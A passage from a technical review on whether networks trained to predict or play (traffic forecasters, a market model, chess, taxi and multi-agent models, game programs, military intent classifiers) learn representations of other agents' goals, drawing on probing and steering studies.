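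Demmler and colleagues replaced these fixed points with points on the road map. Their program finds the vehicle's lane, lists the places the vehicle could legally reach in eight seconds, and reduces them to 64. If someone closed a left turn on the map, the points beyond it would disappear and the forecast would probably adapt. But the adaptation would come from a route-finding program that the designers wrote. Two drivers in the same place would also get the same points even if one was going to the hospital and the other home, whereas the blocked-route test requires a different forecast for each.

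Other recent papers use "intent" in similar ways. In *BLInD* (2026), "driver intent" is a set of probabilities over the car's own path for the next two seconds. The model estimates it from speed, steering, vehicle type and turn signals, without a map. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports that features inside a camera-based planner reveal "route intent" with 98.3 per cent accuracy, although the features were fitted without route labels. This is the route of the car the planner is steering, not an inference about another driver, and any planner that receives its route as an instruction would contain the same information.

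### Passing and yielding at a roundabout

One small model learned a distinction between drivers' actions that nobody had labelled. For *Multi-modal Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Behavior via an Interpretable Model*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2019) filmed a roundabout in Berkeley from a drone and selected 1,534 encounters. In most of them, car A was waiting to enter while car B was driving round towards it. The model had to predict both cars' next second of movement from the previous second.

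During training, the model's encoder compressed the cars' past and future paths into two numbers, and its decoder used these numbers and the past paths to reconstruct the future ones. When the researchers plotted the two numbers for each encounter, cases of passing and yielding fell in different regions. Changing one of the numbers gradually turned a forecast in which car B yields into one in which it passes, while car A's speed hardly changed.

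So the model represented the difference between passing and yielding, and this representation affected its forecasts. But the encoder was given the future path, so the two numbers describe how an encounter turned out. When the model makes a real forecast, it has no future path to encode, so it draws the numbers at random. It can therefore produce both outcomes, but the numbers don't indicate which one the drivers intend.

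The designers supplied the closest thing to a goal, car B's exit. A separate calculation compared the car's track with reference paths through the roundabout, and the network received the result as an input. When Hu and colleagues removed this input, the network produced only one pattern of movement in their example scene and missed the possibility that car B would leave at the third exit. Training on prediction had not taught the network to infer the exits itself, although so few examples and a forecast of only one second made this unlikely.

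### Where the other cars will be

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to anticipation. They trained probes on the models' activations, and others on the raw input, to predict which square of an eight-by-eight grid a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. For SMART, a model that forecasts the paths of many vehicles at once, the activations gave better estimates than the raw input, and the advantage stayed the same or grew slightly as the probes predicted further ahead. In a model trained to imitate individual drivers, the advantage tended to shrink.

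They then edited the network's representation of a neighbouring car to push it towards a different future position, and used a second probe to check whether the plan for the model's own car changed. The plan changed in 40 of 64 cases for SMART and in 36 of 59 for the imitation model. At least some of the time, therefore, these networks use their estimates of where other cars will be. However, the second probe measured a change inside the network, not in how the car drove.

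A network could also predict a car's future position without representing the driver's goal, by extending the car's current movement along its lane, and the probes' advantage was greatest for simple movements such as driving straight. In simulated collisions, the imitation model's signal for the space close to its own car became strong only in the last second. If the model had predicted that the other driver would pull across, the signal should have risen earlier. But these are all cases in which the model failed to avoid another car, so it may usually anticipate better than they suggest.

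### A market model that receives only messages

Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues (2026) believe their paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model*, is the first study of this kind on a model trained directly on order-book data. They trained the model, which has 8.2 million parameters, on messages about eight large American stocks from 2022 to 2025, in windows of 500 messages. It never received the order book itself, so it had to infer the state of the market from the messages. They tested it mainly on data on Google's shares from January 2026, which was not in the training data.

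The model is a *state-space model*, which reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running memory called its recurrent state. This memory contains 65,536 numbers in each of the model's 13 layers.

The researchers' main target was *order-flow imbalance*, a measure of net buying pressure. For each message they calculate b, the change at the best buying price, and a, the change at the best selling price, and add up the differences:

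OFI = Σ (b − a)

If the best buying price stays the same, b is the change in the number of shares waiting there. If someone offers a higher price, b is the number of shares now waiting at that price, and if the best price falls, b is minus the number that were waiting at the old one. The value of a follows the same rule for sellers, except that their offers improve when the price falls. Suppose one message adds 200 shares to the buying queue and a second buys 100 shares from the selling queue. Then b is 200 for the first message, a is −100 for the second, and the imbalance is 300, whether the messages came from one investor or two.

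The table shows the R² of probes' estimates of this and other quantities. The second column gives the R² for an untrained network of the same design, and the third gives it for estimates from a snapshot of the order book. For the last two rows, the snapshot comes from the start of the window, because a later one would contain the answer.

| Quantity | Trained model | Untrained model | Order-book snapshot |
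|---|---|---|---|
| Order-flow imbalance | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Volume traded | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Volatility of the price | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Half the spread | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Shares waiting in the book | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

These controls make the result much stronger than the one for speed in traffic models. The untrained network received the same messages and had the same amount of memory, but its state contained almost no readable information about the imbalance. The result also held for stocks that were not in the training data. R² was close to zero for Meta and Microsoft, mainly because a few extreme bursts dominated the measure. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of values at each end, every stock they show scored above 0.4.

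The location of the probe mattered a great deal. Researchers usually probe a transformer's *residual stream*, the activations that pass from one layer to the next. In this model, probes there got an R² of at most 0.06 for imbalance, volume and volatility. If Mohl and colleagues had probed only the residual stream, they might have concluded that the model had learned almost nothing about these quantities.

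### A running total of buying and selling

The model's design allowed the researchers to calculate how much each past message contributed to the probe's estimate of the imbalance. The newest message contributed 7 per cent, and the last 56 messages together contributed half. In the layer where the probe worked best, the memory had eight parts, called heads. Four of them lost half of their content every 28 to 66 messages, and the other four lost their content within one message. In the untrained network, no head in that layer took more than ten messages to lose half of its content.

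This resembles the linear filter for predicting purchases and sales. With a half-life of 66 messages, the memory keeps only about half a per cent of a message's original weight after 500 more messages. It can track whether buyers or sellers have been more active recently, but it is much less suited to tracking an investor who spreads a large order over several days. The model also trained on windows of 500 messages, so most of the evidence about such an order would lie outside any one window.

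To test whether the model uses the imbalance, the researchers averaged its state over the third of windows with the most buying pressure and over the third with the least, then added multiples of the difference to the state. Over the range found in real windows, the model's probability that the next message would be a buy rose from 0.42 to 0.61. Similar directions for volume and volatility also shifted the model's predictions. The volume direction raised the probability that the next message would be a trade from 0.002 to 0.090. Thirty control directions of the same size, built from shuffled labels, had much less effect.

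After each push, the model generated 50 messages of its own, with mixed results. Pushing volume up raised the median number of shares traded from 25 to 187. A push towards selling produced more selling, but a push towards buying did not clearly produce more buying, and neither moved the price reliably. The volatility push made the model's predictions of the next price less certain but did not make the prices it generated more volatile.

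The state contained little information about the future. A probe on the state explained about 4 per cent of the variation in the price change over the next 25 messages, about the same as a probe on the visible order book. For future imbalance, it explained at most 5 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for the order book, and nothing beyond about 100 messages. A model that had an estimate of how much a large seller had left to sell should be able to forecast selling pressure further ahead. This is only weak evidence that the model has no such estimate, because large investors try to hide their orders and the probes tested only for totals.

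Every quantity in this study is a property of the whole market. The steering experiment shows that the model represents "more buying than selling" and uses it to predict the next order, but does not show that the model represents any buyers. Unlike Acero, who knew the mix of traders in a simulated market, Mohl and colleagues had no record of who sent the messages, so their probes could not have found a type of trader or a trader's goal even if the model represented both.

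### How good the chess player is

Online chess sites give every player a rating, so researchers can check whether a predictor of moves has learned something about the players. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on 16 million games between people on Lichess. The models were trained only to predict the next character in games written in standard notation, and were not given the rules or the players' ratings.

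Karvonen fitted a linear probe to tell whether the player with the white pieces was rated below 1550 or above 2050, which is easier than classifying all players because it leaves out those in between. The probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the larger model and 69.3 per cent on an untrained network. When the probe estimated the exact rating, it was off by 150 points on average, but a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215, because most players in the data had similar ratings.

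Karvonen also steered the model towards higher or lower skill. One way to find the steering direction was to subtract the model's average activations on 2,000 games by weak players from its average on 2,000 games by strong players. The table shows how often the larger model beat the chess program Stockfish at its lowest setting.

| Start of the game | No steering | Towards high skill | Towards low skill |
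|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests an explanation for the drop from 69.6 to 16.7 per cent in the second row. Random moves look like the work of bad players, so a model trained to predict what comes next should continue with more bad moves. Steering towards high skill recovered much of the loss, which suggests that the model could already play better moves but gave them a low probability in such a game.

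This is the best evidence so far that a predictor trained on real behaviour contains a latent agent, at least in the sense of a type. The model infers how well someone plays, stores this in a readable form, and uses it to predict moves. The direction could still represent the quality of the game so far rather than a trait of the player, because the two are closely related in the training data.

Chess is a poor place to look for goals, however, because the rules give every player the same one. Plans, such as attacking the king or trading queens, do vary between games, but Karvonen did not look for them.

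### Male and female flies

In *Learning recurrent representations for hierarchical behavior modeling*, Eyjolfsdottir, Branson and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the movements of ten male and ten female fruit flies from each fly's recent movement and a simplified version of what the fly could see. They trained another network to predict the pen strokes of people writing on a whiteboard. Neither network received any labels for this experiment.

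They then arranged the activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. In the top layer of the fly network, males and females were well separated, although they were thoroughly mixed in the input and output. Lower layers represented momentary behaviour, such as a male extending a wing during courtship. In the handwriting network, the top layer separated the writers, and lower layers separated short strokes from long ones.

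Both networks therefore seem to have learned lasting traits from movement alone. These traits should help prediction, because sex affects how a fly will move next, and handwriting slant and proportions differ between writers. But the researchers did not alter how the networks represented these traits, so they did not test whether the forecasts depended on them. With only 20 flies in one video, some of the separation by sex may reflect differences between individual flies. The researchers did not check whether the networks represented goals, such as which female a courting male was following.

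The network's design affected what it learned. Extra connections let details of movement bypass the upper layers, so those layers could represent slower patterns. In a handwriting network without these connections, no layer represented the writer's identity. With data on flies, removing the connections barely changed the accuracy of the forecasts (the total log loss was 57,903 without them and 57,798 with them). The two results come from different data, but they suggest that networks with nearly the same loss can differ in whether they represent who is acting.

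### Taxis with a known destination

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to predict taxi routes in Manhattan. The pick-up and drop-off points came from real rides, but the records did not include the routes between them, so the researchers generated these as either shortest paths or random walks. Each sequence listed the origin and destination, then directions such as north or south-west.

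The models' first choice for the next turn was legal almost every time, and the one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips. But when Vafa and colleagues tried to reconstruct a street map from the random-walk model's routes, the result looked little like Manhattan. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

In a test similar to the blocked-route test, the researchers also forced the taxis off course. At random steps, they replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, always leaving a possible route to the destination. When they did this at 1 per cent of steps, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99 to 66 per cent, and at 10 per cent of steps it fell to 6 per cent. The model trained on random walks, whose training data included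 many more strange routes, still produced valid routes 51 per cent of the time when they replaced three-quarters of its turns.

These models had the destination in their input and still often failed after a detour, so failing the blocked-route test doesn't prove that a predictor lacks a goal. The predictor may represent the destination but have a poor map or fail to track the taxi's position.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that when the random-walk model made errors, it had mostly lost track of the taxi. Their probes recovered 99.6 per cent of its intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to a different intersection, the model usually chose a turn that led to the destination from there. The errors tended to occur when a taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still far from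 its destination, which almost never happened in training. The model's signal for the taxi's position then weakened, and it confused one intersection with another. Strengthening the correct signal raised the success rate after detours from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent.

So the strange map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed poorly reflected what the random-walk model had learned. Their criticism is better supported for the shortest-path model, from which only 12.7 per cent of intersections could be recovered with the same accuracy.

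The model also contains what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pair of directions in its activations that represent the bearing from the taxi to its destination. They found it by averaging the activations for rides whose destinations lay on each of 16 bearings. When they set the compass to a new bearing, the taxi followed it for 12 moves with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, more than 99 per cent of the taxis' turns were still legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached their destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent. Removing a random pair of directions had no such effect.

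This is much better evidence of a goal inside a network than any of the traffic or market studies provide. The compass reading changes as the taxi moves, while the destination stays the same, and the model needs the reading to get there. But the destination was in the input, so the network did not have to infer it from the taxi's behaviour.

### How to look for an inferred goal

None of these traffic or market studies fitted a probe for a goal that the model would have had to infer about someone else, so the lack of positive findings may mean only that nobody has looked. The goal compass shows that existing methods can find a goal when one is present.

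For traffic, researchers would mainly need complete trips with known destinations. They would train a forecaster on the tracks without the destinations, using several minutes of each trip so that earlier turns give evidence of where the driver is going. They would then test a destination probe on pairs of drivers who look the same at a junction but are going to different places. The probe should do better than both a probe on an untrained network and a direct estimate from the earlier track.

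If it does, the next step is to steer the predictor. Suppose the probe yields a direction for "hospital". The researchers could add it to the activations at several junctions, including one with an unfamiliar closure. The table shows the expected results if the direction stands for the hospital and if it stands only for turning left.

| Junction | If the direction means "turn left" | If it means "hospital" |
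|---|---|---|
| Hospital is to the left | Forecast bends left | Forecast bends left |
| Hospital is to the right | Forecast bends left | Forecast bends right |
| Hospital is to the left, but the left turn is closed | Forecast still bends left, or follows most other cars | Forecast takes the next street that leads to the hospital |

Random directions of the same size should not produce the pattern in the last column. Removing the hospital direction should make forecasts worse for drivers going to the hospital, mainly at junctions where the destination affects the turn.

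The market version needs brokers' records of the large orders they carried out. Researchers would train the model on public messages alone and use the probe to estimate how many shares a particular investor still had to sell. They would then steer the model to raise that estimate and run the market equivalent of the blocked-route test.

A negative result would be hard to interpret without another control, because a probe can fail if it is in the wrong place, as nearly happened with the order-book model, or if the training data were too short for the goal to matter. Researchers could train a second forecaster that receives the destination as an input, as the taxi models did, and run the same probe on it. If the probe finds the destination in the second forecaster but not in the first, the first probably hasn't inferred it, at least in a form that the probe can read.

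## Opponent modelling, where anticipating others is rewarded

A forecaster is rewarded for accurate predictions, while a *player*, such as a poker program or the planner in a driverless car, has to act and is rewarded partly according to what others do. Players can obviously use information about other agents' goals, so they are a natural place to look for latent agents. *Opponent modelling* means building or learning a representation of another agent, whether an opponent or a partner, in order to act better against it or with it.

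### What a player needs to know

A player with a belief state over another agent's goals should choose the action a with the highest expected reward:

expected reward of a = Σ p(g | past) × reward(a, g), summed over every possible g

An ideal predictor would use the belief p(g | past), but here that belief matters only if it changes which action is best. Suppose a driverless car is waiting to enter a roundabout as another car comes round. Entering gains 1 point if the other car leaves at the next exit and loses 20 if it carries on, while waiting scores zero. Entering is therefore better only if the probability that the other car will leave is above 20/21, or about 95 per cent. A planner that estimates this probability at 30 per cent when the correct figure is 80 per cent will still rightly wait, whereas the same error raises a predictor's average log loss by 0.53 nats.

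In other ways a player needs more information than a predictor, because it has to estimate how others would respond to actions it has never taken. If the cars in a record always wait for a gap, a model can forecast the traffic well without learning whether drivers would brake for a car that edged out. A planner deciding whether to edge out needs this information. Game theorists use the term *self-confirming equilibrium* for a situation in which players correctly predict the moves others make but may be wrong about what others would do in situations that never arise. A player can correct such an error by trying the move, which a predictor trained on a fixed record can't do.

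### Three agents and three landmarks

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), Matiisen, Labash and colleagues looked for representations of other agents' targets inside networks that had learned only from rewards. They extended the work in a 2022 journal article with the same title. Three simulated agents move around a flat space with three landmarks. Their reward is highest when every landmark has an agent near it and no agents collide, so each agent has to go to a landmark that the others will not.

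The training method, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), gives each agent two networks. One chooses the agent's movements from its own observation. The other, used only during training, estimates how good those movements are from the observations and actions of all three agents. Each observation consists of 14 numbers: the agent's own position and velocity, and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. The agents have no memory, so they must judge where the others are going from a single observation that doesn't include the others' velocities.

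After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the networks and recorded 4,000 more episodes of 25 steps each. For every step, they fitted linear probes to predict which landmark each of the other agents would cover at the end. Probes on the first hidden layer were right 55 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and their accuracy rose as the episode went on. (The 2018 version reported 50 to 70 per cent.) Probes on the second hidden layer were less accurate, and those on the raw observation or the chosen action were close to chance. The researchers suggest that the second layer holds more information about the agent's own next movement and has lost some of the information about the others.

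Even at the last step, the probes did not reach 100 per cent. One explanation the researchers give is that an agent needs to know only whether its own landmark will be free, not which of the other two agents will take which remaining landmark. As in the roundabout example, the agent would need to predict only the part of the others' behaviour that affects its own decision.

The first layer made the others' targets easier to read, even though the networks had no labels for those targets and no reward for predicting them. But the comparison with the raw observation overstates what the network learned. A linear probe can't calculate distances, so it does badly on raw positions even if the simple rule "each agent goes to the nearest landmark" would do well. The first layer may only put distances into a form the probe can use. An untrained layer might do some of this too, but the researchers did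 not test one. They also did not change the activations to see whether the agents' movements depended on them.

### Agents that relied on familiar partners

The agents in the probe experiment were trained with shuffling, which changes the order in which agents appear in one another's observations from episode to episode. Standard agents were unsuitable because they had developed favourite landmarks, so a probe could score well by always naming the favourite. Agents that always divide the landmarks the same way also have little need to predict one another.

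To test each standard agent with unfamiliar partners, the researchers paired it with two "Sheldon" agents, named after a television character who always insists on the same seat. Each Sheldon agent goes straight to its own fixed landmark, leaving one of the three for the standard agent. The table shows one training run. The "usual choice" rows show how often an agent took each landmark in successful episodes with its usual partners. The "only one free" rows show how often the group covered all three landmarks when that landmark was the only one left for the agent.

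| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, usual choice | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Agent 1, only one free | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2, usual choice | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Agent 2, only one free | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3, usual choice | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Agent 3, only one free | 5% | 2% | 78% |

With their usual partners, the agents covered all three landmarks in 48 per cent of episodes. When paired with Sheldon agents, they did better if the free landmark was their favourite and almost always failed if it was their least favourite. This is like a blocked-route test of the agents being evaluated, rather than of their partners, with their usual landmark taken.

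Besides shuffling, the researchers tried training a single network to control all three agents, and training an *ensemble*, with several versions of each agent, so that each agent had more varied partners. The table shows average success rates over five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training | With usual partners | With Sheldon agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2% (9.8) | 31.0% (29.9) |
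| Shared network | 32.8% (7.7) | 38.0% (5.3) |
| Shuffling | 43.0% (7.6) | 40.4% (5.5) |
| Ensemble | 60.8% (4.8) | 29.5% (32.4) |

Shuffling improved results with Sheldon agents (p = 0.044) and made those results far more even across landmarks. It may have made the agents worse with their usual partners, though not statistically significantly (p = 0.087). The ensemble did not help with Sheldon agents because its members still developed favourite landmarks. Training with more partners was not enough if the same fixed division of landmarks worked with all of them.

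### Using the agent's own policy to infer a goal

The MADDPG networks had no designated place for information about the others. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, provided one. In their method, Self Other-Modeling, the agent's network takes the state of the game, the agent's own goal and an estimate of the other player's goal. The agent estimates that goal as follows:

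1. It starts by giving every possible goal the same weight.
2. When the other player moves, it runs its own network from that player's position, with the two goals swapped.
3. It adjusts the estimated goal to make the observed move more probable, typically ten times per move.
4. It puts the most likely goal into its network and chooses its own next move.

In effect, the agent searches for the goal z that maximises ln π(observed move | other player's position, z, own goal), where π is the agent's own policy. This is the goal that would make the agent most likely to choose the observed move if it were in the other player's position.

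In one test, two agents collect coins of three colours, with four coins of each. Each agent has a colour that the other can't see. Their shared reward is the square of the number of coins collected in the first agent's colour, plus the square of the number in the second agent's colour, minus the square of the number in the third. Collecting all 12 coins earns 16 points, while collecting only the eight in the agents' own colours earns 32, so the agents do better if each infers its partner's colour early.

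Agents using Self Other-Modeling collected significantly more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour. Three kinds of comparison agent collected about equal numbers of each colour. Two of these were trained to predict their partner's next move, and they chose correctly from five options about half the time. They could therefore forecast behaviour fairly well without using the partner's goal to choose coins. Their networks may still have contained some information about the goal, but Raileanu and colleagues did not probe them.

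In a competitive game where two agents needed the same scarce ingredients, Self Other-Modeling won about 75 to 80 per cent of games against the comparison agents. Its advantage was smaller in a third game, where one agent had to hold a door open for the other. Across the three games, it identified the other player's goal in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes. An agent given the true goal still did better.

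The method assumes that the other player plans as the agent does, and so would act as the agent would with the same goal. This avoids the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, that many combinations of goals and planners fit the same behaviour. The method worked because the players had learned the same games in similar ways and the designers had supplied the list of possible goals. Drivers and traders differ much more from one another, and nobody has a complete list of their goals.

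### Reconstructing the other agent's view

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did not need a list of goals. Their method, local-information agent modelling (LIAM), has an encoder that compresses the agent's own observations and actions into a short list of numbers, z. During training, a decoder tries to reconstruct from z what the other agent is observing and doing at that moment. The loss for each step is:

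loss = ‖reconstructed observation − true observation‖² − ln p(true action | z)

The second term is the ordinary log loss for the other agent's action. After training, the agent no longer needs the decoder and chooses its actions from z and its own current observation. The reward doesn't train the encoder, so LIAM is a predictor that supplies information to a player.

In one of the three test games, each agent has to reach the landmark that matches its own colour, but only its partner can see that colour. The agents can send each other messages. After ten steps, the decoder could recover both the partner's action and the agent's own colour from z with more than 90 per cent accuracy. At step 7 of one episode, the decoder wrongly gave the agent's colour as blue, and the agent set off for the blue landmark. The agent kept sending different messages, and the partner's reactions corrected the estimate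 to red.

In all three games, LIAM's rewards were closer to those of an agent that received the other agents' actual observations and actions than to those of an agent with no explicit model of them. The other agents used the same ten policies in testing as in training, so the results don't show how LIAM would do with agents that follow new policies.

Papoudakis and colleagues also trained a version that reconstructed only the agent's own action and next observation, the variant most like an ordinary sequence predictor. It earned the lowest rewards of the versions they compared in the message game. Predicting the agent's own data gave the encoder a less useful summary of the partner than reconstructing the partner's data did.

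LIAM also depends on the other agent's actions affecting what the player observes. Otherwise, the encoder can learn only an average over the possible partners. *SLICR* (2026) uses a similar encoder and also trains it to predict the others' next five actions. The paper notes that different strategies may look identical from one agent's own history.

### Which part of the future to predict

Researchers who build opponent models must choose what the model predicts, and they often call the prediction "intention" whatever they choose. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) at the University of Cambridge tested four choices: the opponent's next action, what the opponent currently observes, a future state of the game, and the player's own future rewards. None of these is the opponent's goal, and the player's future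 rewards don't depend on the opponent alone.

They trained a separate encoder for each choice and compared players that used one encoder with a player that used a mixture of all four, which they call MIX. If eₖ is the output of encoder k, the mixture is:

z = Σ wₖ ⊙ eₖ, summed over the four encoders

The symbol ⊙ means each number in eₖ has its own weight. A small network sets the weights from the current outputs, and it learns to do so from the player's rewards.

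| Game | Single encoders that did well | MIX compared with the best of them |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | Opponent's observation, future state | Slightly worse |
| Predator and prey | Own future rewards | About equal |
| Collecting food on a grid | Own future rewards | Better |
| Football against six opponents | Opponent's next action, among others | Better |

Every individual encoder did poorly in at least one game. The opponent's observation is useful in Kuhn poker because it includes the hidden card. An encoder that predicted next actions was competitive in the football game but generally did poorly elsewhere. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues estimated that each encoder generally contributed between 10 and 45 per cent of the mixture, and no encoder contributed the most in every game.

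They also tested whether the encoder for future rewards had learned anything about the opponent's identity. A linear probe on its output identified the opponent well above chance in all three games tested, and better than a probe on an untrained encoder. The opponents followed fixed policies, so this is evidence that the encoder distinguishes types of opponent. An encoder can learn to do this because opponents affect the player's rewards differently, without learning what any of them is trying to achieve.

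### Strong play without a model of the opponent

Some of the best game programs don't try to learn about the opponent they are facing. They aim for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option at random a third of the time. This breaks even against everyone, including an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. A player who spotted that habit could always play paper and win 0.25 points per round on average, but would then lose every round if the opponent switched to scissors. Modelling the opponent can therefore earn more, at the price of a new weakness. (In more complicated games,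 equilibrium strategies can also profit from opponents' mistakes.)

The poker program DeepStack follows this approach in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that it beat professional players by a statistically significant margin in a study of 44,000 hands. Before each action, the program calculates a new strategy from two lists. One gives the probability of each hand DeepStack might hold, given its past actions. The other gives an upper limit on what the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand.

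DeepStack doesn't keep a running estimate of which cards the opponent probably holds. Neither list needs updating when the opponent bets, whereas the counter at the junction changed with every action of the driver. The program does calculate how a hypothetical opponent who plays well could respond, but it doesn't represent the actual opponent's habits.

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and wins by capturing the opponent's flag. DeepNash, the program in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), learned an approximate equilibrium by playing against itself and ranked among the all-time top three on the Gravon games site. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later program, Ataraxos, won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of 20 games against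 Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. The games took place over three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could look for weaknesses.

Before each move, Ataraxos uses a "belief network" to generate guesses about the opponent's hidden pieces, then plays out its options on the resulting boards. The network learned from games that Ataraxos played against itself, so it estimates which pieces a copy of Ataraxos would probably have in those places, even when the opponent is Niemeijer. Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the network during training to help it handle positions that human players might produce, but it does not represent any particular human's style. As in chess, the rules fix the opponent's overall goal.

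### A predictor that also plays

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google combined the two roles in one network. The network learns to predict the next action, observation and reward in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 100 rounds, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

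To choose an action a, the agent uses its predictor p as a simulator. It plays out the next 15 rounds many times to estimate the total reward Q(a), then adjusts the predicted probabilities of its own actions:

π(a | history) ∝ p(a | history) × exp(βQ(a))

Here β sets how strongly the estimated rewards count. The agent plays using these new probabilities, and the researchers retrain the predictor on the resulting games, so the predictor learns how others respond to moves that were rare in the original data.

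During training, half of an agent's games were against other learning agents and half were against simple opponents. Each simple opponent had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which opponent it faced. In a separate test, an agent trained only against the simple opponents quickly adapted to its opponent and approached the best response within a single game.

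Agents trained on the mixture learned to cooperate with each other. But agents ended up defecting if they trained only against another learning agent, or if they received a description of the opponent at the start of each game and so had no need to infer it. Weis and colleagues' explanation is that an opponent can push an adaptive agent towards cooperating, and that when two such agents push each other, both learn to cooperate. The experiment is good behavioural evidence that varied opponents lead a network to infer their types. However, the simple opponents have no goals, and the researchers did not look for the inferred types in the network's activations.

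### How far this carries over to passive predictors

A passive forecaster of the landmark game would benefit more than Matiisen and colleagues' agents from representing where everyone was going. Confusing the other two agents' targets would make its predictions less accurate, but would not hurt a player whose own landmark was free either way. This holds only if the forecast reaches far enough ahead for the targets to matter. The results for ToMnet, which learned agents' preferences from prediction alone, support this expectation. The failures with Sheldon agents also suggest that a forecaster trained on one stable group would learn the group's fixed habits, because those would predict nearly everything in its training data.

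Self Other-Modeling and LIAM are weaker evidence about traffic and market models because their designers gave them a list of goals or the other agents' observations, which public records of traffic and order flow don't contain. The versions closest to passive prediction were the least successful at using information about others. However, those comparisons measured rewards, and a network can contain information that a player never learns to use.

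The poker and Stratego results suggest that a system's success is weak evidence that it models its opponents. A trading program that makes money may have a good general strategy and no model of the traders on the other side. Equilibrium play is less helpful on the road, where both drivers lose from a crash. At a narrow bridge, "you go first" and "I go first" are both equilibria, so a driver has to know which one the other expects. A forecaster predicting who will cross first also has to infer which one the drivers expect, and the approach of the two cars may be its only evidence.

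Researchers could compare the two kinds of training directly in the landmark task. They would record games between varied agents, then train one network to play and another, of the same size and with the same observations, only to forecast the recorded games. They could then fit the same probes to both networks and steer each one's estimate of where another agent is going. If the forecaster's predicted path and the player's choice of landmark both changed to match the steered estimate, prediction alone would have produced the kind of representation that players use.

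## Predicting adversaries from incomplete and deceptive military data

Unlike the agents in the landmark game, a military opponent usually has reason to hide where it is going. It may stay out of radar coverage or move in a way that misleads observers. Outside researchers also have few real records to study. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* notes that air combat data are rarely public, for security reasons, and that earlier studies relied on their own simulations without explaining how they generated them. Accuracy figures from different papers are therefore not comparable, and much of the published evidence comes from simulated aircraft and video games.

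### Classifying intent and forecasting movement

Most published military systems perform *intent classification*. People define categories such as "attack" and "reconnaissance" and label the training examples, and the model learns to assign new examples to the same categories. A forecaster receives no such labels, so only forecasting can show whether a model learns to infer intentions from being trained to predict. As in traffic research, both kinds of work use the word "intent". The "intent prediction module" in *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (Fu and Yang, 2026), for example, forecasts the future paths of hostile aircraft.

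For *A GRU-Based Method for Predicting Intention of Aerial Targets*, Teng, Song and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 samples from a combat simulator. Each sample had 12 successive readings of 16 quantities, such as altitude, heading and whether the aircraft's radar was on. A computer program used fixed rules to label each sample with one of seven intentions, and experts corrected the ambiguous cases. Their classifier agreed with these labels 90.5 per cent of the time. To do so, it had to reproduce the rules and the corrections, which it could do without representing what any pilot wanted.

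The evidential-reasoning system, from July 2026, has a similar problem. Its designers labelled a stretch of simulated flight as attacking if the target pointed at the observer's aircraft and was closing on it. The classifier's inputs include how much of the time the target was doing each of these. Its 93 per cent accuracy on intent therefore largely measures how well it recovers this definition. An aircraft that approached only as a distraction would count as attacking.

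### Unfamiliar tactics in AeroIntent

AeroIntent, released in October 2026, is a harder test because the flight programs used for testing do not appear in the training data. Chen and colleagues ran each program in three simulated places with 15 combinations of airframe and payload, which gave 990 flights. Every mission has the same mix of payloads, so a classifier can't succeed by learning that drones carrying bombs usually strike.

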